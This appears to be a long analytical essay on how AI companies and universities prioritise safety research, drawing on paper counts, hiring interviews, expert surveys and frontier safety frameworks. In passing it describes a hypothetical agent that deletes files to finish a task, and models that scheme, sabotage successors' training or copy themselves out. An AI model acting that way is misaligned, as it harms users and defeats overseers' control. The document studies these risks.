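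Research on safety by design has stayed rare, as predicted. This research would make it possible to set a numerical limit on the chance of alignment or control failing, but the Future of Life Institute found no public plan at any of the nine companies that set one.

Interpretability kept its place, as expected, but the work changed in ways that a count of papers by category does not show. The Google DeepMind team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards partial methods that help with a particular problem, and it now relies more on substitute tasks to measure progress. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict a shift like this, because measurable work attracts effort. The team also gave scientific reasons, including the field's record of successes and failures.

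### Few papers on harms in everyday use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers came from six American universities and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

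Safety and reliability made up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities' papers. Companies concentrated on alignment and testing, two areas that grew quickly. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched for papers on high-stakes uses, such as medicine and finance, and on harms such as misinformation, persuasion, false answers and breach of copyright. These made up about 4% of all of the companies' generative AI papers, not just those on safety, so the figure does not show what share of their safety research addressed such harms.

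Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a company has little commercial reason to publish evidence that its chatbot misleads patients or keeps lonely people talking, since this could put off customers or attract regulators. The other is that people concerned about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, see the model itself as the source of danger and therefore study it more than the ways people use it.

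Their data only partly support the commercial explanation, because universities don't sell chatbots and still only about 6% of their papers covered the same subjects. Comparing the share of each group's papers on each subject shows where the groups differ.

| Subject | Companies' papers | Share of 1,527 | Universities' papers | Share of 3,578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
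| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| False answers and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Universities devote a clearly larger share of their papers to medicine and misinformation than companies do. The shares are about equal for persuasion and addiction, where a company would seem to have most to hide. Companies devote twice the share that universities do to false answers and coding errors, which customers notice. This fits the narrower commercial explanation that companies study a harm when reducing it improves the product. However, the numbers are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

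Universities may also be a poor comparison. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that industry has captured much academic research, because companies have the money, computing power and talent, and academics follow their lead by testing and improving their models. If they are right, companies and universities could neglect the same harms for commercial reasons. They found ten papers on harm to users' thinking or mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025.

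Besides academic capture, Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that legal requirements, commercial interests, the ease of recognising a harm and the prospect of quick progress influence what researchers study. They acknowledge that this list relies heavily on their own perception. The ease of recognising a harm could explain why companies and universities have similar gaps in their research. A single output can show a violent image, but it can't show that someone is gradually losing the habit of thinking problems through.

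The part of the explanation about existential risk has less support, because the dataset doesn't record what the researchers believed. Strauss and colleagues rely instead on the history of the field, in which alignment research and model testing grew partly out of writing about existential risk. But alignment work also improves products, so either concern about existential risk or commercial interest could produce the same pattern.

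The categories used by Delaney and colleagues separate the two motives a little better. Three of the 80 papers are on control, model organisms or safety by design, which address catastrophic risk and offer little immediate profit. So concern about catastrophe evidently did not decide what companies published. But sales alone do not easily explain the 19 papers on interpretability, whose economic benefits are indirect and hard to predict.

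### Safeguards in use but not in print

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database, which includes university research. Two of the four are about reviewing advertisements on Google. Yet companies rely on filters every day, and Anthropic's general release of Fable 5 depended on them.

This is partly because companies describe their safeguards outside research papers. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which cover a new model's protections as well as its test results. Delaney and colleagues left out research that companies released in forms other than papers. OpenAI's description of how it monitors coding agents could be missing from both kinds of count for the same reason.

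The counts also depend on how papers are classified. A paper on stopping users from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice could count as robustness, security, alignment or safeguards. The conference count has a safeguards category with 199 papers, about 9% of the safety total, which is still a minority but far more than four. Delaney and colleagues note that the control method in which one model checks another's code closely resembles earlier work on helping people evaluate models. Under their scheme, such work could fall under human feedback.

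Work on safeguards is also less likely to become a paper. Publishing how a filter works can help people evade it, so Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private. Much of the work is also engineering. A team that makes a known type of filter faster and more accurate may make a product much safer without discovering anything a conference would accept. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, that they focused on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and that most of their work was unpublished.

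Differences in how often companies publish each kind of work could greatly distort a count of papers. Suppose a company completes 50 alignment projects and 50 safeguard projects of the same size, and publishes 30 of the first and five of the second. Someone counting its papers would conclude that it does six times as much alignment work as safeguard work, when it does equal amounts. Because nobody outside the companies knows the true publication rates, the absence of control papers before August 2024 can neither support nor refute the critics' claim that companies favour safeguards.

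### Why companies keep safety research private

Companies have some good reasons to keep safety research secret. Publishing a way to get round a model's protections could help criminals while the model is still in use, and publishing other research might help rivals build more capable systems. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that early findings may cause a false alarm, and that a model trained on papers about AI misbehaviour may become more likely to misbehave.

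A company may also withhold research mainly for its own benefit. If it knows how to make a model more reliable, it can use that as a selling point as long as rivals cannot copy the method. It may also want a head start in case new laws require the same protections. Publishing a method that works but costs too much could be embarrassing, because people would ask why the company doesn't use it. Publishing a serious problem without a solution is awkward for similar reasons. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author that papers on such problems were much harder to publish.

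In a 2025 study of why self-driving car firms rarely share crash data, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The comparison with AI is imperfect. As a reader of the essay pointed out, a passenger benefits directly from a safer car, whereas a customer who chooses a safer AI company receives only a tiny share of the benefit from any reduction in catastrophic risk. The reader concluded that AI companies have a commercial reason to keep secret their methods for preventing ordinary faults, but not methods that help only against catastrophe.

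Publication practices differ between companies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In the data collected by Strauss and colleagues, Google DeepMind's publications fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, before the Financial Times report appeared.

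Accounts from OpenAI conflict. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but acknowledged being unusually willing to ignore pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported resistance to such research on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers described a policy that favours publication, even at some commercial cost, though teams weigh a paper's value against the effort of writing it. These accounts come from a handful of people. The essay's author thinks most unpublished safety work is probably explained by ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

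Companies may be growing more secretive in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that developers became less transparent about their main models in 2025, after improving the year before, and that the most capable systems were the least transparent.

Secrecy affects some alignment research as well as safeguards. Research on honesty and on overseeing models that are hard to check can also make models more capable, which gives a company a reason to keep its best results private. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish and appeals to the technical staff whom companies want to hire. Paper counts therefore probably overstate how much interpretability work companies do compared with their work on safeguards and commercially valuable alignment.

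### One company's habits and the size of a paper

In the earlier version of their count, Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers. They suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than any incentive common to the industry. The sample includes only three companies, so one research group can change what the companies appear to prioritise overall.

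A company's choice of website can have a similar effect. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind on the companies' own research pages up to 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the item concerned safety. The share of safety work appeared to rise at OpenAI and fall steadily at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site for alignment research, which Finke had not searched. Finke planned a corrected version.

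Even a complete list would not give the share of research effort that goes to safety. Companies publish little of the work that makes their leading models more capable, which makes safety's share look larger. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes safety's share look smaller there. Finke thought the biggest fault was that every item counts equally. A blog post that took one person a week counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year, and neither shows how much computing power the work used.

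## How training and hiring steer researchers

A company's research also depends on who works there and what they know how to do. Professional training could influence safety work in three steps. Degrees and fellowships teach people particular methods. Employers then hire people skilled in those methods, partly because they can test that skill. Once hired, researchers choose problems that their methods can solve. If they succeed, students learn from their papers and the same methods spread.

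A team's existing skills do not always determine which problems it works on. People learn new methods at work, and an employer may look for skills that its team lacks. Managers may also choose a problem first and then hire specialists for it.

### One fault, four professions

The AI agent described earlier sometimes deletes files to finish a task. A machine learning researcher would probably gather examples of the fault, train the model to avoid it and measure how often it still happened. A computer security specialist would start by checking what the agent can access, then remove its permission to delete files and keep a backup. The specialist would not need to know why the agent deletes files, but would plan for it finding a way round the restriction.

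Safety engineers learn from accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They might ask why the agent had access to the only copy of the files, who should have checked its work, and whether a deadline led someone to skip the check. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, explain that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX, business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker. But the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

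A mathematician or philosopher might ask whether retraining removes the model's tendency to delete files or only stops the deletions that people notice, and whether the same would be true of a much more capable model.

| Training | Usual sign of success | Safety work that comes naturally | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A better score on a test | Learning from human feedback; safety evaluations | Faults that no test measures |
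| Computer security | Attackers fail, or do little damage | Control-oriented measures; protection against theft | Why the model behaves badly |
| Safety engineering | The whole organisation prevents or contains accidents | Investigating near misses; giving someone authority to stop a release | Dangers with no past accidents to study |
| Mathematics and philosophy | A proof or a clearer concept | Foundational alignment research | Whether the theory fits real systems |

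These are only tendencies, and many researchers have more than one kind of training. A profession can also change which options its members see as alternatives. Kroll and colleagues group alignment, benchmarks and filters together because all of them try to improve a technical component. In their view, a company choosing between retraining a model and filtering its answers may be neglecting the same problems either way, such as rushed schedules and staff who are afraid to report bad news. However, they reject studying disasters from hypothetical future AI, so their approach offers little help with a model that has unwanted aims and can act on them.

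The field's methods can change. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk of human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned such worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Alignment, control and interpretability all grew out of that agenda, so technical training does not by itself favour one of them over the others. It may have more influence on what the whole field leaves out. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that the focus on technology sidelined AI's complex effects on society, though the field has since broadened to include areas such as system safety.

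### Familiarity and belief among AI experts

Training may influence what researchers work on partly by shaping what they believe about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. (P(doom) means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical terms.

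The answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who expected future AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always turn off a misbehaving system. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

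The two clusters are sets of correlated views, and many people held views from both. Most respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in Field's summary, 77% in the detailed results), but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Many respondents did not know the safety field's basic vocabulary. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's summary overstates how unfamiliar the idea was by saying that only 21% had heard of it.

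People who knew such AI safety terms were more worried. Another term was scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

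Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The survey cannot show this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Someone could also learn both the terms and the beliefs by joining a community of worried people. Knowing a term also doesn't show what a person studied, since someone with a machine learning degree could have picked it up from a blog.

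The sample makes comparisons between professions even harder. Safety researchers were 9% of respondents, and most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the study. All nine of that group's average scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the scores come from only seven people.

One part of the survey could have shown cause and effect, because Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This does not show that training has no effect, since five minutes of reading is far less training than a degree.

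An earlier survey suggests that expertise in building AI does not necessarily make people care more about alignment. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the researchers, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but as a group they placed less importance on making AI trustworthy and aligned with human values than the American public had in 2018.

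Neither survey asked respondents to choose between alignment and control, and their beliefs about AI do not determine which they would choose. Someone who sees AI as a tool may care most about filters against misuse, while someone who expects AI to develop its own drives has reason to work on both alignment and control.

### How specialists rate 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which research deserves support. They listed 105 technical areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers in those areas, to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so.

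Each person gave two scores from 1 to 5. The importance score showed how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score showed how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows a selection.

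| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
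| 54 | Mathematical verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 59 | Theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| 69 | Training on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds its solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Respondents rated tests and monitoring highly and theory poorly. They chose which fields they knew well enough to rate, so the low scores for theory were not simply a result of engineers dismissing it. Even the eleven people who rated mathematical verification gave it middling scores. But the results do not show a general preference for control over alignment, or even for practical work over theory. Training on AI feedback, a practical alignment method, ranked 69th. Respondents also considered some protections around the model difficult. They rated access control at 4.75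 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and preventing a model from copying itself out of the company at 4.00 and 2.75.

The scoring itself favours work that produces results soon. Eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get a model to report the information it has even when the evidence people see is misleading, scored 4.25 for importance, slightly above control of untrusted models. Its tractability score was 3.25, so its promise was 13.8, compared with 17 for control. Ranking the two areas by importance alone would reverse their order. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition disadvantages research that needs more time or money.

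Too few people rated the areas to support fine distinctions between them. The top area's importance score comes from three people. Twelve people rated building AI systems whose safety people can verify, a form of safety by design, but respondents disagreed about it more than about any other area. Training affected which areas appeared in the ranking. Of those who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and no area of fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy received enough ratings to be ranked.

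About half of the respondents who gave their position were academics, and over a quarter had research jobs in industry. The scores combine everyone's answers, so they cannot show whether company researchers favour monitoring more than academics do. Splitting the scores by employer would not help much, because in some areas it would mean comparing one person with two.

### What safety teams want from recruits

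MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has twice interviewed people who employ such researchers. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews with researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. It divides researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors develop new ideas that link experiments with theory. Amplifiers manage people and projects.

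Safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind most wanted experienced Iterators, followed by Amplifiers. They had a long list of experiments to run. Almost every job also required excellent software skills, because recruits had to work with very large existing codebases. Few organisations of any kind wanted more Connectors, though most would make an exception for someone with a record of good ideas. Academics valued Connectors more than the companies did.

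Iterators are also easier to recognise than Connectors. An employer can compare how many papers two candidates have written, or how quickly they finish a programming test. Recognising a good Connector usually took several experts weeks of conversation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about measurable work applies to hiring too, because an employer in a hurry has a reason to hire people whose skill it can measure.

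The interviews help separate the effects of training and hiring. Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, but few employers wanted them, so a lack of interest among newcomers does not explain why teams had so few Connectors. However, yams and colleagues thought many of these applicants lacked the experience to refine their ideas, so employers may have been rejecting weak candidates rather than conceptual work itself.

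Fellowships may influence research more by choosing people than by teaching them. The main research phase of the MATS fellowship lasted only ten weeks, and yams and colleagues found it more reliable to pick applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". A former fellow who later builds safety evaluations at a company may have learned that skill during the fellowship or had it before joining.

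In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update by MATS. At the leading AI companies, researchers tried out new safety ideas and separate implementers put them into products. An implementer might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly filled the implementation jobs with engineers they already employed. MATS fellows had a better chance of getting a research job, especially if they knew a subject such as evaluating language models. Much of the work that reaches customers therefore depends on people trained in general software engineering.

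Even a complete set of public job adverts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not show whether staff chose their problems because of their training. An advert lists the skills a company requested on one date, but not whom it hired or how many similar jobs it filled internally. A request for strong programming and experience with large models would suit a team building monitors as well as a team changing how models learn.

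The demand for Iterators does not clearly favour control research either. Two of yams and colleagues' examples of Iterators, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, are known for interpretability, while their examples of Connectors include Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop control research. Employers prefer people who can make quick progress on an established line of research, whatever its topic.

That preference may not last, since most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up, so these forecasts have no track record. If they are right, companies' research could change even if what universities teach does not.

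### Hiring within a small community

Teichman found that there were too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. This shortage may also give senior researchers bargaining power. Organisations therefore wanted recruits who needed little help, and they relied on people they knew to find them. They gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, than to qualifications, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

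Recruitment of this kind can also pass on a community's ideas. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people concerned about existential risk formed a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university club, reads about the dangers of advanced AI, follows the forums and later builds language models at a company. By then, the community has influenced both the student's career and the research the student reads.

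Ahmed and colleagues wrote, in a passage that Kroll and colleagues quote, that the community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar warning from their study, that close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation could lead researchers to think too much alike. The study describes how ideas spread but does not measure how often employers reject good candidates who think differently. Members of the community also disagree sharply, including over whether control research is worth doing.

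People from other professions seem to find AI safety hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, policy and operations. They described moving into the field as the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is too small to show how common this is. But if safety engineers face the same difficulty, companies may rarely hear from the profession most likely to question their schedules and lines of authority.

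### Does the field reward easy problems?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offers an explanation that depends less on training. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The essay describes two hypothetical computer science graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge for a few months, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and switches topics. Bob works on debate between AI models and gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His results are visible to everyone, although it is hard to measure whether they make disaster less likely. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on easier problems, even if they started with the same training and equal interest in the hard ones.

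Wentworth adds two further causes. Some newcomers see no way to begin on a hard problem, so they turn to something easier and then find a reason to justify the change. Companies also choose among theories. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is too difficult for racing to be safe, while the other's views leave some room for it. The executive adopts the second view as company policy, and the version that spreads through the company is even friendlier to racing. This thought experiment is not evidence about a real executive, but it describes how commercial pressure could affect which researchers gain influence without anyone telling them what to conclude.

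Training matters more in Wentworth's remedy. In the essay, Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He argues that their typical members lack the technical skill to make progress on the hardest problems, which takes roughly the ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He later explained that physicists have an advantage mainly because they know a wide range of applied mathematics, which lets them borrow tools from other problems.

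A reply challenged this account of recruitment with figures from MATS. Only about 20% of recent fellows were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, while student groups ranked sixth. But MATS is only one programme, and a professional may have first learned of the field through a student club years earlier.

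Other critics questioned whether anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky on the subject, and theorists' lists of the core problems differ. A researcher who spends ten years on a supposedly fundamental question may therefore waste as much effort as one who keeps choosing easy questions. One critic thought much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight was a sensible focus on solvable problems.

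Another critic argued that work that looks shallow may be the beginning of a solution. Neural networks turned out to be a large step forward in AI, though some language researchers had long insisted that they only imitated the surface of language and made no progress towards real understanding. Wentworth replied that every field produces plenty of poor work, and that the trouble with alignment is that the poor work spreads most successfully. But Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, saying it might be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

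In this essay, Wentworth assumes without argument that most alignment research is too easy. The selection argument can still be sound, since Wentworth admits that the easy problems might also be the right ones. The argument also concerns difficulty more than commercial value. Delaney and colleagues considered debate, Bob's supposedly easy subject, far from practical use. Interpretability, which Wentworth treats most favourably, is among the subjects on which companies have published most. Wentworth's case against control research is a separate argument.

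Introductory courses may also steer researchers by changing what newcomers see first. One reader complained that BlueDot, which runs a widely recommended AI safety course, had dropped its module on the theory of agents. The reader also said that articles about training on human or AI feedback made up three-fifths of BlueDot's short introduction to why alignment is difficult. If so, the course would direct beginners towards methods that companies already use, though it may simply be preparing them for existing jobs.

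Short grants add to the pressure. One researcher said they felt pushed to produce papers quickly because the next grant depended on visible progress, and that stable funding made it easier to spend time learning. A supporter of MATS wanted some fellows to have one or two years of funding without reapplying every six months. Such grants would also help test Wentworth's explanation. If fellows with secure funding moved to harder problems, that would suggest deadlines had been holding them back. If they kept to the same topics, their training or judgement would be a more likely reason.

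## What company policies and risk reports count as safe enough

Before each major release, a company has to decide whether its protections are good enough. The largest developers have published rules for that decision in their frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports that apply its rules to particular models. These documents are better evidence of what executives will accept than research papers, which show what staff worked on, but they still leave executives a lot of discretion.

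### From a dangerous ability to a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, starts from the disasters the company wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A model crosses the first threshold if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's specialists judge this from tests and other evidence. The policy does not specify the tests in advance because Anthropic thinks AI is changing too fast.

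For models past this threshold, Anthropic promises to run classifiers at least as robust as the first version it used for this purpose, and to exempt only trusted users from them. It also promises to test the classifiers by attacking them, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program. Together, these protections should support a strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

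After the internal review, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis of the remaining risk is adequate and how it affects release. They must also explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic does this for its models as a group every three to six months, and publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

A second threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that every developer secure such models against well-resourced attackers, at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Its commitment for its own models is to apply protections at least as strong as those for the first threshold to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers.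 Anthropic can therefore meet this commitment and still fall short of its recommendation for the industry.

No step in this sequence depends on the model's aims. The danger comes from people, so safeguards can meet the whole requirement.

### When the danger is the model itself

Misalignment is harder to deal with this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make that a model is safe. Suppose the worry is that a model used inside the company might sabotage its successor's training. The developer can argue that the model lacks the skill to do this unnoticed (inability), that monitoring and restrictions would stop it (control), or that it is unlikely to try (alignment).

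Anthropic accepts all three. The argument it recommends may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, a developer will probably need some combination of restricted access and code review, tests of whether the model can commit sabotage, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Only the last concerns alignment, and the wording "some combination" does not make it compulsory. Anthropic must include alignment evaluations in its risk reports, but the policy sets no result that a model must achieve.

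Anthropic's plans for alignment are more specific at its highest threshold, which concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better methods normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean about an 81-fold improvement in a year. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to check the model's tendencies systematically, using interpretability and deliberate attempts to fool Anthropic's own auditing methods. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble.

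OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI calls an ability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. A model with a High ability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a Critical ability needs them during development too. OpenAI lists alignment training and outside oversight among the possible protections against a misaligned model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is more exploratory about misalignment. Its first proposed measure is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and it leaves for further research how to handle a model that can scheme without writing its reasoning down.

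| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Protections against weapons misuse; a published analysis of remaining risk | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | An adequate safety argument once a model reaches a critical level |
| Can safeguards alone be enough? | Yes for misuse; possibly for misalignment | Yes for misuse; possibly for misalignment | Yes for misuse; monitoring is the first answer to misalignment |
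| Evidence about the model's aims | Reported for each covered model, with no pass mark | One possible ground among several | Mainly tests of whether the model could scheme |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body |
| Can rivals' conduct loosen the rule? | Yes | Yes, under stated conditions | Yes |

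In all three companies, the people who judge whether the protections are sufficient work for the company or sit on its board.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first policy promised more than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of what other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

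Anthropic gives competition as the reason. If one developer stopped to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but says it wants to prepare for it.

Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will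 not necessarily delay. In the more likely case of a close race in which some competitors are careless, none of these promises requires Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic may also justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to that from other companies' models. To use invented numbers, a model that would create a 1% chance of disaster on its own might add only 0.1 percentage points if similar models were already on sale. Each company could make the same argument about the others, and the total risk would stay high. As a check, when the argument plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the risk report. The company must also acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms and describe what it has done to press for regulation.

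The economic models of racing described earlier differ on how much one company's caution can achieve. In models where that caution slows rivals down, the company's commitment has to be convincing, and a promise that lapses when rivals race is less convincing.

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. Amodei listed costly choices the company had made anyway, including its strict biological filters and its support for a Californian safety law. In November he also announced a pause in the general release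 of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). These choices show that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but they don't address Calvin's point about what the company has bound itself to do when the cost is higher.

Calvin also objected to a second, weaker document that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance. He said it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Under the Californian law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company therefore has a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that its main policy stays focused on the risks it considers most serious.

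### How much the industry has promised

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

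| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

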